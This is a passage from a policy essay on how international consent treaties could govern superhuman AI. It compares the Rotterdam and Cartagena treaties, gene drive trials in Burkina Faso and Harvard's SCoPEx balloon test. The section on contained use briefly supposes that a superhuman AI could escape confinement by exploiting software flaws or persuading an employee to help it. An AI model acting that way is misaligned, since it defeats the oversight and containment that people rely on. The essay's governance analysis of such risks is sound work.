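A treaty that required consent for superhuman AI would need a trigger, such as a list of capabilities, to determine which systems it covered. If the negotiators copied Annex III, Browne's proposed British ban could count as the first notification, since refusing to approve first-time use is enough. A country in another region could supply the second, and a committee of experts could recommend a listing by a two-thirds vote. The United States or China could then block the listing by objecting, and no developer would have to ask anyone for consent.

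These two countries would be in the position of the asbestos exporters, with much more money at stake. They could likewise argue that a listing would frighten off customers and investors, that no other technology would offer the same benefits, and that the evidence does not meet the criteria. The last argument would be harder to answer than it is for chrysotile, because doctors have counted asbestos deaths, while nobody has yet seen a superhuman AI cause a catastrophe.

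A blocked listing would also do more harm with superhuman AI than with chemicals. When the parties fail to list chrysotile, any country can still ban it at home, as many have. Those countries lose the exporter's help in enforcing the ban, but they can keep most of the asbestos out. A national ban on superhuman AI would give no such protection, so the international trigger would matter far more.

The builders of AI have more reason to cooperate than asbestos exporters do, in one respect. An exporter can send much of the danger abroad, while Americans and Chinese would be as exposed to a runaway system as everybody else. I wouldn't rely heavily on this difference, since Russia uses chrysotile at home and still blocks its listing.

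The negotiators could instead let a majority decide what goes on the list. But the 2023 vote suggests that countries expecting to lose such votes would fight the rule itself, and a list that bound only the countries that ratified it would achieve little if the United States or China stayed out. Writing the trigger into the treaty itself would be safer, because no later meeting would have to approve it. The leading AI states might refuse to sign, but the others would know that before relying on the treaty. With a list like Annex III, they might discover the leading states' opposition only when they tried to add something to the list. Countries have kept chrysotile off Annex III since its listing was first considered in 2006, and a developer might build a superhuman AI in much less time.

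## The Cartagena Protocol: agreement under scientific uncertainty

The Rotterdam Convention normally covers a chemical only after governments have banned or severely restricted it and every party has agreed to list it, so one objection can keep a chemical out. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, on trade in living modified organisms, instead applies its consent procedure to the first import of any such organism for release into the environment, unless the parties jointly decide that the organism is unlikely to do harm (Article 7(4)). The parties decide by consensus in practice, so one objection keeps the organism under the procedure. An importing government can also refuse an organism before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

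### What the organisms are, and why importers wanted a say

The Protocol belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a 1992 treaty on conserving nature. The CBD's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) defines a living modified organism as one with a new combination of genetic material produced with modern biotechnology, such as recombinant DNA. Viruses and sterile organisms count. A modified maize seed also counts, but flour milled from it doesn't, because flour isn't alive.

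Gupta (2001) explains in *Advance Informed Agreement* that the United States insisted on much of this vocabulary. The United States wanted "advance informed agreement" (AIA) because people associated "prior informed consent" with hazardous substances, and it wanted "living modified" to draw attention away from genetic modification.

In 1998 the United States grew 74% of the world's modified crops by area, and Argentina and Canada grew most of the rest. These three, with Australia, Chile and Uruguay, negotiated as the Miami Group. They wanted predictable trade, with import decisions based only on a scientific risk assessment. The European Union, where public opposition was growing, also wanted the decisions to allow for precaution. Developing countries wanted to consider social effects as well, such as the loss of traditional livelihoods or dependence on seed owned by foreign companies.

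Importing countries had good reason to act before harm was proven. A released organism can reproduce and cross with its wild relatives, so a government that waits may be unable to undo the damage. Many developing countries also had few people who could assess the risks, as the Protocol's preamble acknowledges.

### One import, step by step

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell Zambian farmers maize seed that it has modified to resist insects. Because both countries are parties to the Protocol, Brazil must notify Zambia's competent national authority in writing before the first shipment, or require the company to do so (Article 8).

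Annex I lists what the notification must contain. Zambia learns which gene the company inserted, where the gene came from, how the company inserted it and what traits resulted. It also learns the quantity of seed, the intended use and the habitats where the plants might persist or spread. The company must supply an existing risk assessment and advice on safe handling, and report the results of any notifications it sent to other countries. If Brazil has banned the seed at home, the notification must give the reasons.

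Suppose the notification arrives on 1 March 2027. Zambia has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it and state whether it appears complete (Article 9). By the same date, Zambia must tell the company whether it must wait for written consent or may ship after at least 90 days without a reply (Article 10(2)). The Protocol therefore allows tacit consent, but only if the importing government chooses it. Zambia can also choose to follow its own biosafety law if that law is consistent with the Protocol.

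Zambia must have the risk assessed before it decides (Article 15). It can require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. Under Annex III, the assessors first identify any new characteristics of the maize that could harm biodiversity or human health where it will grow. They estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, combine the two into an overall risk, and advise whether that risk is acceptable or manageable. They use unmodified maize as the comparison.

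Charging the company for the assessment spares a poor government the expense. Letting the company do the assessment is more questionable because it has an interest in the result, although under Article 21 it cannot keep the summary confidential.

Zambia must decide within 270 days of receiving the notification, so by 26 November. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also ask for more information, which pauses the deadline until the information arrives, or extend the deadline by a stated period. Zambia must post its decision on an online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and give reasons unless it approves unconditionally. It must consult the public in accordance with its own laws (Article 23), but the government still decides on behalf of the farmers and their neighbours.

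Zambia can change its decision at any time in light of new scientific information, as long as it explains why (Article 12). Brazil or the company can ask for a review if the evidence or the circumstances have changed, and Zambia must answer within 90 days. A reversal would stop further shipments but wouldn't remove maize already growing.

### When the importer doesn't answer

If Zambia misses the November deadline, its failure to reply "shall not imply its consent" (Article 10(5)). The same rule applies if it never acknowledges the notification (Article 9(4)). Unless Zambia has opted for tacit consent, the seed stays in Brazil as long as Zambia does not reply. This rule is stronger than the Rotterdam Convention's, which mostly protects a silent importer for only a year. The Basel Convention also keeps waste in the exporting country until the importing state consents in writing, but it gives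 that state no deadline.

The rule matters most to governments with too few officials. The CBD's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) reports that 94% of the parties it covers had permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% thought they had enough.

Exporters can object that a government can block a product without explanation by not replying. Zambia would have to give reasons for a refusal, and the company could ask it to review them, but if Zambia never decides, there is nothing to review. Still, treating silence as consent would reward exporters for writing to overworked offices, and nobody can recall an organism that was released because a letter went unanswered. While it waits, the exporter loses sales in only one country. With superhuman AI, one silent government might hold up a project everywhere, so the same rule would cause much larger losses.

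### Refusing without proof of harm

Suppose instead that Zambia's experts study the maize and can't tell how much damage it might do. Under Article 10(6), this uncertainty does not prevent Zambia from taking a decision to avoid or minimise the potential harm. Zambia may refuse the maize on this basis, or it could allow a small planting and monitor the results. Annex III adds that a lack of knowledge does not necessarily show either that a risk exists or that it is absent.

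The Miami Group thought precaution was too vague to be a rule and that governments would use it to protect their own farmers. One American delegate told Gupta that the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration was "so wide-open that you can drive a truck through it". The EU, developing countries and environmental groups had argued that caution under scientific uncertainty is part of good science, and they welcomed Article 10(6) as the first operative precautionary rule in a global environmental treaty.

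The Miami Group said that the article allowed nothing more than existing trade rules did. Gupta doubts that it was the breakthrough its supporters claimed, and thinks the wording can support the Miami Group's view. The article mentions uncertainty about the "extent" of harmful effects, which an exporter could read as requiring evidence that some harmful effect exists before a government may take precautions. That reading is possible but rather strained, because the article refers to "potential" effects, and the extent of a potential effect could turn out to be zero.

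The exporter's reading would defeat the purpose of a precautionary rule for superhuman AI, because a developer could argue that uncertainty about the extent of a harm counts only once the harm itself is established. A treaty on AI would have to state plainly that a government may refuse while it is still uncertain whether the danger exists.

Choosing a baseline for comparison would also be harder for AI. Many rich countries test modified foods for "substantial equivalence" to conventional ones. A 1999 article in *Nature* called this a "pseudo-scientific concept" that gave regulators an excuse not to require toxicological tests, but experts from two UN agencies concluded in 2000 that no available alternative would give better assurance of safety. People have eaten ordinary maize for thousands of years, whereas a developer that compared a new model with its predecessor might be using a baseline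 only a few months old.

Developing countries got less than they wanted on social effects. Article 26 lets a government consider them only if they arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, and only in ways consistent with its other international obligations. Their lead negotiator, Tewolde Berhan Egziabher of Ethiopia, called an earlier draft of the article "useless" because of the second condition. Gupta found that India's main worries about imported modified crops were socioeconomic, but that its negotiators presented them as risks to health and biodiversity so that they would be taken seriously. A consent procedure for AI with equally narrow grounds could lead a government that mainly objects to becoming dependent on a foreign company to present its objection as another kind of risk.

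### The limits set by trade law

A precautionary refusal can still break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on health and plant protection requires governments to base import restrictions on scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, they may restrict imports provisionally, but they must seek more information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Article 10(6) of the Protocol sets no such time limit. The preamble doesn't settle which treaty prevails, since it provides both that the Protocol changes no existing obligations and that this doesn't make it subordinate to other agreements.

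The main test was EC–Biotech, a case that the United States, Canada and Argentina brought against the EU in 2003. The EU had stopped approving modified crops, and six of its members had banned products that the EU had approved. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had effectively suspended approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay". It also ruled against the national bans because the six governments had not based them on a risk assessment. The governments couldn't rely on the exception for insufficient evidence, because the EU's scientific committees had been able to assess the products.

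The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether governments may require approval before sale. It also held that it did not have to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, because the three complaining countries had not joined it.

A study group of the International Law Commission criticised this last point. WTO members rarely all belong to the same environmental treaty, so under the panel's approach the WTO would have to consider almost no such treaties when interpreting its own rules. Critics also thought the panel made the exception for uncertainty too narrow, because experts can often complete an assessment and still be unsure about long-term effects.

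The panel's defenders can answer that the United States never accepted the Protocol, and that other states shouldn't be able to reduce its trade rights by signing a treaty among themselves. The ruling on the bans is also reasonable within its limits, because a government that has a favourable assessment from its own scientists should have to explain a refusal.

The finding on delay is harder to reconcile with the Protocol. A government that never answers a notification has not consented under Article 10(5), but it may be causing undue delay under WTO law. It would be safer to refuse openly and publish an assessment that states what remains unknown. If a government refused a foreign AI service, the WTO's rules on trade in services would probably apply instead, and these have exceptions for protecting human life and essential security. Even so, it would be better for an AI treaty to state which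 agreement prevails than to leave the question to a trade panel.

### What escapes the procedure

Several kinds of movement fall outside advance informed agreement:

| Movement | What applies instead |
|---|---|
| Organisms for contained use, such as laboratory research | The importing country's own standards (Article 6(2)) |
| Organisms in transit | Any rules the transit country makes (Article 6(1)) |
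| Crops for food, feed or processing | A notice on the online register, and the importing country's own law (Article 11) |
| Medicines for people that other international agreements cover | Those agreements, and any risk assessment the importing country requires (Article 5) |
| Trade with non-parties | A duty to act consistently with the Protocol's objective (Article 24) |

The exemption for food and feed is large because it covers the bulk shipments of maize and soybeans that make up most of the trade. A government that approves such a crop for its own market must post the details on the register within 15 days, and it is then up to other governments to notice and respond. A developing country without a suitable law can declare that it will decide on first imports within 270 days, after a risk assessment. Missing that deadline does not normally imply consent or refusal (Article 11(7)). Maize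 imported as food or feed can still grow, so a farmer who plants some of it releases the organism without anyone having gone through the procedure.

The Protocol also has a serious gap because it does not bind non-parties. Only parties to the CBD can join it, and the United States signed the CBD but never ratified it. Argentina, Canada and Australia have not joined the Protocol either. An American company that sells seed to Zambia therefore has no duty under the Protocol to notify anyone. Zambia can still require consent under its own law, if it has one. According to the CBD, only 55% of the parties it examined in 2020 had fully introduced the measures they needed, including 30% in Africa and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

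### Whether training a model is "contained use"

AI developers could find the contained-use exemption very attractive. They could argue that a company training a model on its own computers has released nothing, so it should need consent only when it offers the model to the public.

The Protocol's definition of contained use is stricter than that. The work must take place in a facility, which a data centre clearly is, but specific measures must also control the organism and "effectively limit" its contact with the outside environment and its impact on it (Article 3(b)). A locked building therefore isn't enough if the organism can escape through the drains.

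A model that trains on isolated computers, with nobody acting on its output, might meet this test. A model that can browse the internet during training, or that writes software for the company's other systems, probably would not. Isolation is harder to judge for a superhuman AI than for a modified mouse, because the AI might find a flaw in the software that confines it or persuade an employee to help it. The developer would have to show that its containment measures work against a system more capable than the people who designed them.

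There is a reasonable case for some exemption. Researchers need to study an AI system, like a modified organism, before anyone can make an informed decision about releasing it, and requiring consent for every experiment would also stop safety research. But scientists who modify an organism usually know roughly what they are making and can work with small quantities, while a training run may produce a system whose abilities surprise its developers. The most dangerous step may be over before they test it. If loss of control during development is one of the main dangers, exempting all training would leave that danger outside the consent rule.

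Under the Protocol's exemption for contained use, importing countries keep the right to assess the risks of laboratory work and set standards for it, and 80% of the parties in the 2020 analysis regulated contained use. An AI treaty could exempt small or well-isolated training runs on similar terms. But an outside body would have to check the isolation, because the only government with authority over the data centre might want the project to succeed.

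If an organism escapes and may cross a border, the country of origin must notify the states that could be harmed as soon as it knows of the escape, and consult them about the response (Article 17). It does not have to seek their consent. Each state needs a contact point to receive these warnings, but the CBD's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists 25 parties, including Brazil and Romania, that had not provided one. The committee also found many cases in which parties had reported illegal or accidental movements to the secretariat but had not shared the information on the register.

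### How often governments have used the procedure

Governments have rarely used advance informed agreement. In the 2020 analysis, only 19 parties, or 21% of those that answered, had received a notification of an import for release into the environment during the reporting period. Fifteen had decided on one. Of these, seven reported approving an import with conditions, two reported approving one unconditionally and two reported prohibiting one.

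These figures count countries, not notifications. They are lower than the 34% of parties that had received a notification in an earlier round of reports, but that round did not limit its question to one period. More recent figures may be hard to get. The CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out the indicators for the latest review, and none of them counts notifications or import decisions.

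The exemptions probably explain much of the procedure's low use. Most of the trade is in food and feed, and several of the largest exporters are outside the Protocol. Companies may also avoid countries they expect to refuse, in which case the procedure would deter imports without leaving a record.

Governments have done much more biosafety work outside the procedure than within it. The CBD's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020) reports that almost two-thirds of parties had carried out risk assessments in the same period, about three times the share that had received a notification. Many of these assessments must have concerned food crops or organisms that the country was developing itself. The Protocol may therefore have done more by getting governments to write biosafety laws than by making exporters ask for consent.

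That work is still incomplete. In June 2026 the compliance committee named 13 parties that had not identified any competent national authority, the office that an exporter is supposed to notify. It was also concerned that several parties had taken no measures or had only draft or temporary ones.

### The Nagoya Protocol and genes sent as data

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which is under the same convention, requires consent from the country that provides biological material rather than the country that receives it. A company that wants to study a plant or microbe for its genes must normally get the providing country's prior informed consent and agree with it on how to share the benefits. The country can refuse, or it can ask for royalties or a share in the research.

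This worked only while researchers needed the physical sample. Once a laboratory has sequenced an organism's genes and uploaded the sequence to a public database, a company elsewhere can download it and build the useful gene from scratch. Customs officers have no physical sample to stop at the border, and the company may not know which country the original sample came from. Many developing countries argued that the consent rule should cover sequence data too. Others replied that the Nagoya Protocol covers only biological material, and that asking permission for each of millions of sequences would severely hinder research.

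In 2022 the parties to the CBD agreed to share the benefits of sequence data collectively, and in November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, they agreed on how to do it. The databases stay open. Larger companies that profit from the data are expected to pay into a common fund, with a guideline of 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The list of industries expected to contribute includes artificial intelligence services that work with such data. The Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

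The fund is simple to run because nobody has to trace a sequence to a particular forest. But the decision doesn't legally require companies to pay, and most haven't. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes the fund as "nearly empty" two years after governments agreed on it. National laws could make payments compulsory, although a country acting alone might worry about driving companies away.

Import controls would be as easy to avoid with AI models as with gene sequences. A developer can send a finished model abroad as a file, or keep it at home and let foreigners use it over the internet, and a treaty that controlled only physical imports would cover neither. A levy on AI companies could still raise money from these uses, which governments might spend on safety research or on people who lose their jobs. But countries that accept a fund in place of consent give up the power to refuse. That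 may be tolerable when all they stand to lose is a share of the profits from a new drug. With superhuman AI, they would be accepting payment for a danger they could no longer keep out, so a consent rule would have to apply before a developer trains the model.

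## Gene drives and a geoengineering test

Under the Cartagena Protocol, a government can refuse modified seed because an exporter has to ship it. Some technologies would cross borders without an exporter. Mosquitoes can carry an engineered gene into another country, and particles high in the atmosphere drift around the world. Researchers have planned outdoor tests as steps toward both technologies, in villages in Burkina Faso and above northern Sweden. Each time, they had to decide whose permission they needed to test a technology that could eventually affect many people who had never heard of it.

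### An inherited change that spreads

An ordinary gene on one of a parent's two matching chromosomes passes to about half of the offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals survive. If every offspring of a carrier inherits the drive, and carriers breed as well as other animals, a drive that starts on 1% of the relevant chromosomes would be on 72% of them after seven generations and on more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene would stay at about 1%.

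Target Malaria, a nonprofit research consortium, wants to use a gene drive that reduces the fertility of malaria mosquitoes. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project has shown in laboratory cages in Italy and the UK that the drive could shrink a mosquito population. A drive released in one village could in theory spread across much of Africa, and removing it would be very difficult.

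### What governments agreed in 2018

In November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision 14/19, which calls on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives. It sets three conditions for considering the release of organisms carrying gene drives into the environment, including experimental releases. Scientists must first have assessed the risks of the particular case, and measures must be in place to avoid or reduce harm. The third condition concerns the consent of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities".

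The parties qualified the consent condition heavily. It applies "where appropriate" and "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". Governments can choose between "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent" (FPIC) and "approval and involvement". The weakest words are "sought or obtained", because a researcher who asked a village for consent and was refused would still have sought it. The decision also only "calls upon" governments to do these things. However, it doesn't limit the affected communities to those in the country of release, so a village across the border could count.

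Some campaign groups had wanted a moratorium but still welcomed the decision as a landmark, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018). It reports that Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, said the decision put controls on gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) describes the decision as "cautious but supportive" of developing the technology. Both sides could claim success because the parties had set conditions without prohibiting anything.

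Governments have since become less interested in strict rules, according to *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Tsioumani and Rabitz, 2025). In 2022 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol commissioned voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive mosquitoes, and in 2024 they "welcomed" it without formally adopting it. An expert group had also named gene drives and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife as priorities for the convention, but the parties only "noted" its work and turned to helping countries develop their own biotechnology.

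Tsioumani and Rabitz attribute this partly to economic interests. Brazil, China and India now have large biotechnology industries, and some African governments are considering gene drives against disease. *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* (2025), by employees of the chemical company BASF, which has an interest in looser rules, argues that the greater attention to benefits is welcome and that the earlier focus on precaution held the technology back. The change shows how difficult it would be to strengthen the consent wording now that more governments hope to profit from biotechnology.

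### How the village of Bana agreed

Malaria kills about 14,000 people a year in Burkina Faso, and mosquitoes there increasingly resist insecticides. Target Malaria, working with a national health research institute, IRSS, planned to release sterile males first, then modified males that could breed but carried no gene drive, and only later mosquitoes carrying a gene drive. It planned the first release for Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds some 20 kilometres from the institute.

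Pare Toe and colleagues, writing for the project, explain how it sought the village's agreement. IRSS researchers began by finding out who held authority, through 35 interviews and 15 group discussions. They worked with villagers on a glossary in Dioula, the local language, because some of the concepts had no direct translation. Since many residents couldn't read, the researchers explained the trial with large pictures and a play. Agreeing on how to record the decision took long discussions, because villagers valued a person's spoken word while the researchers needed written evidence.

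The researchers drew up a list of people who could speak for Bana, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2017 they also brought in a team to audit the process. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed on the village's behalf. Households could still refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their homes.

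A few months before the release, the institute surveyed the village again. Of 148 people, 143 agreed with the research, and 138 said the mosquitoes were not dangerous. Understanding was lower, with only 76 of 126 able to describe a release of males that would leave no offspring. The paper reports this share as 56%, but it is 60%. The representatives then confirmed their approval verbally.

On 1 July 2019 the researchers released about 6,400 sterile modified males, along with about 8,500 unmodified siblings. They wanted to learn how long the males survived and how far they flew, and did not expect the release to reduce malaria. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* reports that the modified males died sooner and flew less far than their unmodified siblings.

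This was a much more patient process than Kebaowek had at Chalk River, but the project designed it, carried it out and judged the result. Two of the three auditors came from Target Malaria. The auditors found good understanding in Bana but gaps in the project's analysis of how power relations could affect the decision. Most of the people surveyed were household heads, who were talking to the institute that wanted their agreement, so some may have answered out of politeness.

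*Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* quotes a representative from Bana who said the researchers "didn't tell us about the risks, only the advantages". Another critic said the people who signed had understood nothing about the project. The article casts doubt on these claims by citing surveys that show villagers' knowledge of mosquitoes and malaria improved a lot between 2014 and 2019. That answers the second complaint better than the first, since a person can learn how mosquitoes breed without learning what might go wrong with modified ones. Pare Toe and colleagues also leave it unclear whether villagers were told about the risks, because they list the contents of the information sheet twice and only one list mentions risks.

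### Why nobody needed each villager's consent

Patients can refuse to join a medical trial, but a resident of Bana could avoid the mosquitoes only by leaving the village. If the researchers had needed everyone's consent, a single objector could have stopped the release for everyone. The World Health Organization therefore advises against individual consent for open releases, unless researchers take samples or data from people, and calls for "community authorisation" instead. Its guidance leaves open how a community should give that authorisation.

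*Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) reports a discussion of this problem that Target Malaria organised with two African research bodies. Participants preferred "community agreement", meaning permission on terms the community has negotiated. They thought "consent" suggested individual rights. They also rejected FPIC, partly because the project did not work in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples. Rejecting FPIC for that reason is a reasonable way to keep the Indigenous right distinct, but decision 14/19 also mentions local communities, so the decision could support asking for FPIC in a village like Bana.

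The workshop participants found it harder to decide which communities should have a say. They suggested that people at a release site might need to agree directly, while those in the wider area where researchers monitor the mosquitoes could take part through local authorities. This works well enough for sterile males, which leave no offspring. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* points out that with a gene drive, most Africans could count as stakeholders wherever the trials begin, and recommends involving regional and multinational bodies. A regional body could represent many countries, but few villagers would have any contact with it.

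Nobody has settled what should happen if neighbouring communities disagree. Participants at the workshop thought the question was important but not urgent, because a gene drive trial on that scale was unlikely for some years. But as with the NWMO's promise in Canada, a fair rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows which communities will refuse.

In *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, Singh (2019) asks what researchers owe people whom the work could affect but whose consent they never seek. Advance notice and a way to complain would be a start. Compensation would also help if something went wrong, though it would be hard to prove that a gene drive from another country had caused a particular harm.

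Thizy and colleagues say communities should be able to renegotiate or end their agreement. Ending it would have stopped further releases of the sterile males, and those already released would soon have died. But gene drive mosquitoes could remain in a village after it withdrew its agreement.

### How the state ended the project in 2025

The second phase began in Souroukoudingan, where the 2017 audit had found that people knew less about the project than people in Bana did. The researchers did more to inform them, and the village later agreed to a release. Target Malaria (2025) says it also had permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies, both issued in July 2025, and approval from a research ethics committee.

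*After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that on 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes whose offspring would be almost all male. These mosquitoes could breed but still carried no gene drive. A week later, police searched the institute's staff and their vehicles and sealed the laboratories. On 22 August the government halted all of Target Malaria's work in the country. The scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sent a team to Souroukoudingan to spray insecticide.

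The research ministry announced the end of the project six weeks after the biosafety agency it supervised had issued one of the permits. In its account, Target Malaria says it had complied with national law since 2012 and mentions no finding that the mosquitoes had harmed anyone. A coalition that monitors biotechnology in Burkina Faso had strongly criticised the release, according to APAnews (2025). Other opponents had accused the project of using villagers as "guinea pigs".

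Supporters think stopping the project does great harm. Bed nets and indoor spraying have not brought Burkina Faso close to eliminating malaria, and mosquito control over a whole area would protect people who can't afford anything else. Target Malaria had required the village's agreement before starting the trial, but that agreement gave the village no right to have the trial completed and could not keep the project going after the state changed its mind.

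The state had more options because it changed its mind only a week after a release in one village, when the mosquitoes had had little time to breed. If they had carried a gene drive and the state had waited several years, spraying one village would have achieved little. By then, the mosquitoes might also have spread to countries that had never issued a permit.

### A balloon flight without particles

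Large volcanic eruptions temporarily cool the earth by putting particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above ordinary weather. Solar geoengineering would imitate this by spreading particles that reflect some sunlight back into space. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), started by professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch, was meant to show how such particles behave.

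In the main experiment, a balloon would release a small plume of particles about 20 kilometres up. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, explains that the same balloon would then measure changes in the particles, air chemistry and light scattering. The Keutsch Group planned to release less than two kilograms of calcium carbonate, a substance found in limestone and used in toothpaste, and said this would pose "no significant hazard to people or the environment".

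The Keutsch Group planned its first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the winch, propellers, power and communications. The balloon would have carried no particles and no equipment to spread them. The researchers called it a fairly standard flight and estimated that there had been more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019. They chose Sweden largely because no American operator could offer a suitable launch in time.

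The Swedish Space Corporation's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) likewise described the flight as a test of technology. The state-owned company had launched balloons from Kiruna for decades and expected this one to land where very few people lived. That makes a landing safer, but the Saami, the region's Indigenous people, herd reindeer across large areas where hardly anyone lives.

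### The Saami Council's objection

Nobody from the project consulted the Saami. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), a study from the University of Bristol, reports that the Saami learned of the flight from the Indigenous Environmental Network, which belongs to a campaign against geoengineering. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to SCoPEx's advisory committee. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objects to the lack of consultation and warns that the technology could have catastrophic consequences.

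The objectors worried mainly about what the test flight could lead to, rather than about the balloon falling on someone. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* acknowledges that the first flight would test only equipment, but says the flight's purpose was to prepare for a later release of particles. The researchers gave a convincing answer about physical safety, but did not address the argument that a harmless flight can help to develop something dangerous.

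Harvard had set up the external advisory committee in 2019 to review the project, and the researchers had promised not to fly without its recommendation. At the end of March 2021 the committee advised postponing the flight. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021), an AFP news report, quotes the committee's advice that "societal engagement should occur in Sweden before any SCoPEx research" there. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, saying scientists were divided over geoengineering. The Keutsch Group supported the delay.

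The committee then proposed a "listening-based engagement activity" in Sweden, as quoted in The Harvard Crimson, and expected a flight in 2022 at the earliest. But the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down* says there was no acceptable reason to carry out the project "in Sweden or elsewhere", and more than 30 Indigenous organisations joined the council's call for Harvard to abandon it.

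SCoPEx never flew. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, written on Harvard's behalf, Shaw and Stock write that the researchers had suspended the work by August 2023 and that Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing it. The Saami Council welcomed the decision, but Shaw and Stock don't say how much the council's campaign contributed to it. Harvard is continuing other research on solar geoengineering.

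In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024), some members of the advisory committee argue that common rules, set in advance, could reduce such conflicts. According to Scientific American, the committee's final report recommends starting engagement as early as possible, involving social scientists, not assuming what local people will worry about, and planning how to respond to their concerns. The project did not meet the first recommendation in Sweden, where the researchers had chosen the launch site and the launch month before anyone asked the Saami.

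### Who counted as affected

Target Malaria mainly sought agreement from people who lived where its mosquitoes would fly. By that standard, SCoPEx needed to ask only people near the launch site and under the balloon's likely path. The Saami Council considered what the finished technology could do to the climate, which would give people all over the world a reason to object. If Target Malaria had used the Council's standard in 2019, it would have had to consult people far beyond Bana before its release, even though the sterile males couldn't establish a population.

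The narrow standard is easier to apply, but it gives researchers some control over whether they get consent. If one village refuses, they can look for another, and the people who would live with a gene drive years later may never have a say. The broad standard covers those people but may be impossible to satisfy, because some community will nearly always refuse.

A small experiment can raise the problem even within one people. *Dimming the midnight sun?* describes a project that fertilised the ocean off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in western Canada, with the approval of one of two Haida councils. The council was a recognised body, but many Haida people opposed the project and felt that the council did not speak for the majority, so its approval did little to settle whether the Haida had consented.

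The Bristol study contrasts the Swedish flight with a cloud-brightening test near Australia's Great Barrier Reef, where researchers obtained consent from an organisation of the area's traditional owners and one of its observers took part. Better consultation might have made the dispute in Sweden less bitter, but it probably wouldn't have produced consent, because the Saami Council rejected the technology itself. Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* argues that consultation cannot resolve the technology's risks.

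Refusals can also affect people who were never asked. If gene drives work, a government that keeps them out could leave children in neighbouring countries exposed to malaria. Blocking research on reflecting sunlight might deprive people in very hot countries of something they would want to use in an emergency. The Saami had a strong claim to be consulted about a flight over their land, but a much weaker claim to decide for everyone else. The Harvard researchers had no mandate from the rest of the world either.

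### Agreeing to a test or to the whole programme

Researchers have good reasons to ask for consent to one test at a time. People can only judge a technology if someone studies it. If objectors can stop a harmless test because of what it might lead to, they may prevent anyone from finding out whether their fears are justified. Bana's representatives could agree to a release of sterile males without committing the village to a gene drive. Separate consent for each test suits people who are curious about a technology but undecided.

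Opponents answer that programmes become harder to stop once they begin. *Dimming the midnight sun?* says Indigenous peoples have learned from other projects that an early refusal is often their only chance to stop one, since developers later point to the money already spent. A successful first test also attracts funding and gives the researchers a team and equipment they will want to use again.

Burkina Faso ended Target Malaria's work in the country after 13 years, and Keutsch gave up SCoPEx after Harvard spent years reviewing it. But Target Malaria was a nonprofit and SCoPEx was a university project, and neither had customers waiting or a rival about to finish first. It would be risky to expect a company with billions of dollars invested in AI to be as easy to stop.

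Target Malaria's approach is a partial compromise. The project told people in Bana that the sterile males would not reduce malaria and were a step towards later phases, so they could consider the purpose as well as the test. For this to be fair to people elsewhere, a later refusal would have to be able to stop the programme. Bana could refuse a gene drive on its own land, but it couldn't stop the project releasing one nearby.

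### Research, training or release of AI

A law on superhuman AI could require consent before researchers work on the methods, before a developer starts the training run, or before anyone outside the company can use the finished system. Decision 14/19 makes consent a condition of releasing an organism into the environment, even for an experiment. For work in contained facilities, it asks only for measures to prevent or reduce harm.

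Requiring consent to research would let people refuse before anyone had spent much money, and would address the Saami Council's complaint that a harmless first step can lead to a dangerous technology. But the same research can improve translation software or help people control AI systems, and much of it needs only a small team. An authority could hardly identify all the work that might lead to superhuman AI, and would risk stopping safety research.

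A training run is a better target because the largest ones need so many chips and so much electricity that they are easier to find. Refusing consent at this point would prevent the system from existing. The main drawback is that the public would have to rely on forecasts, since the results of a training run can surprise even the developer. Developers can also make a model more capable after the main run, so consent to training might not cover the resulting system.

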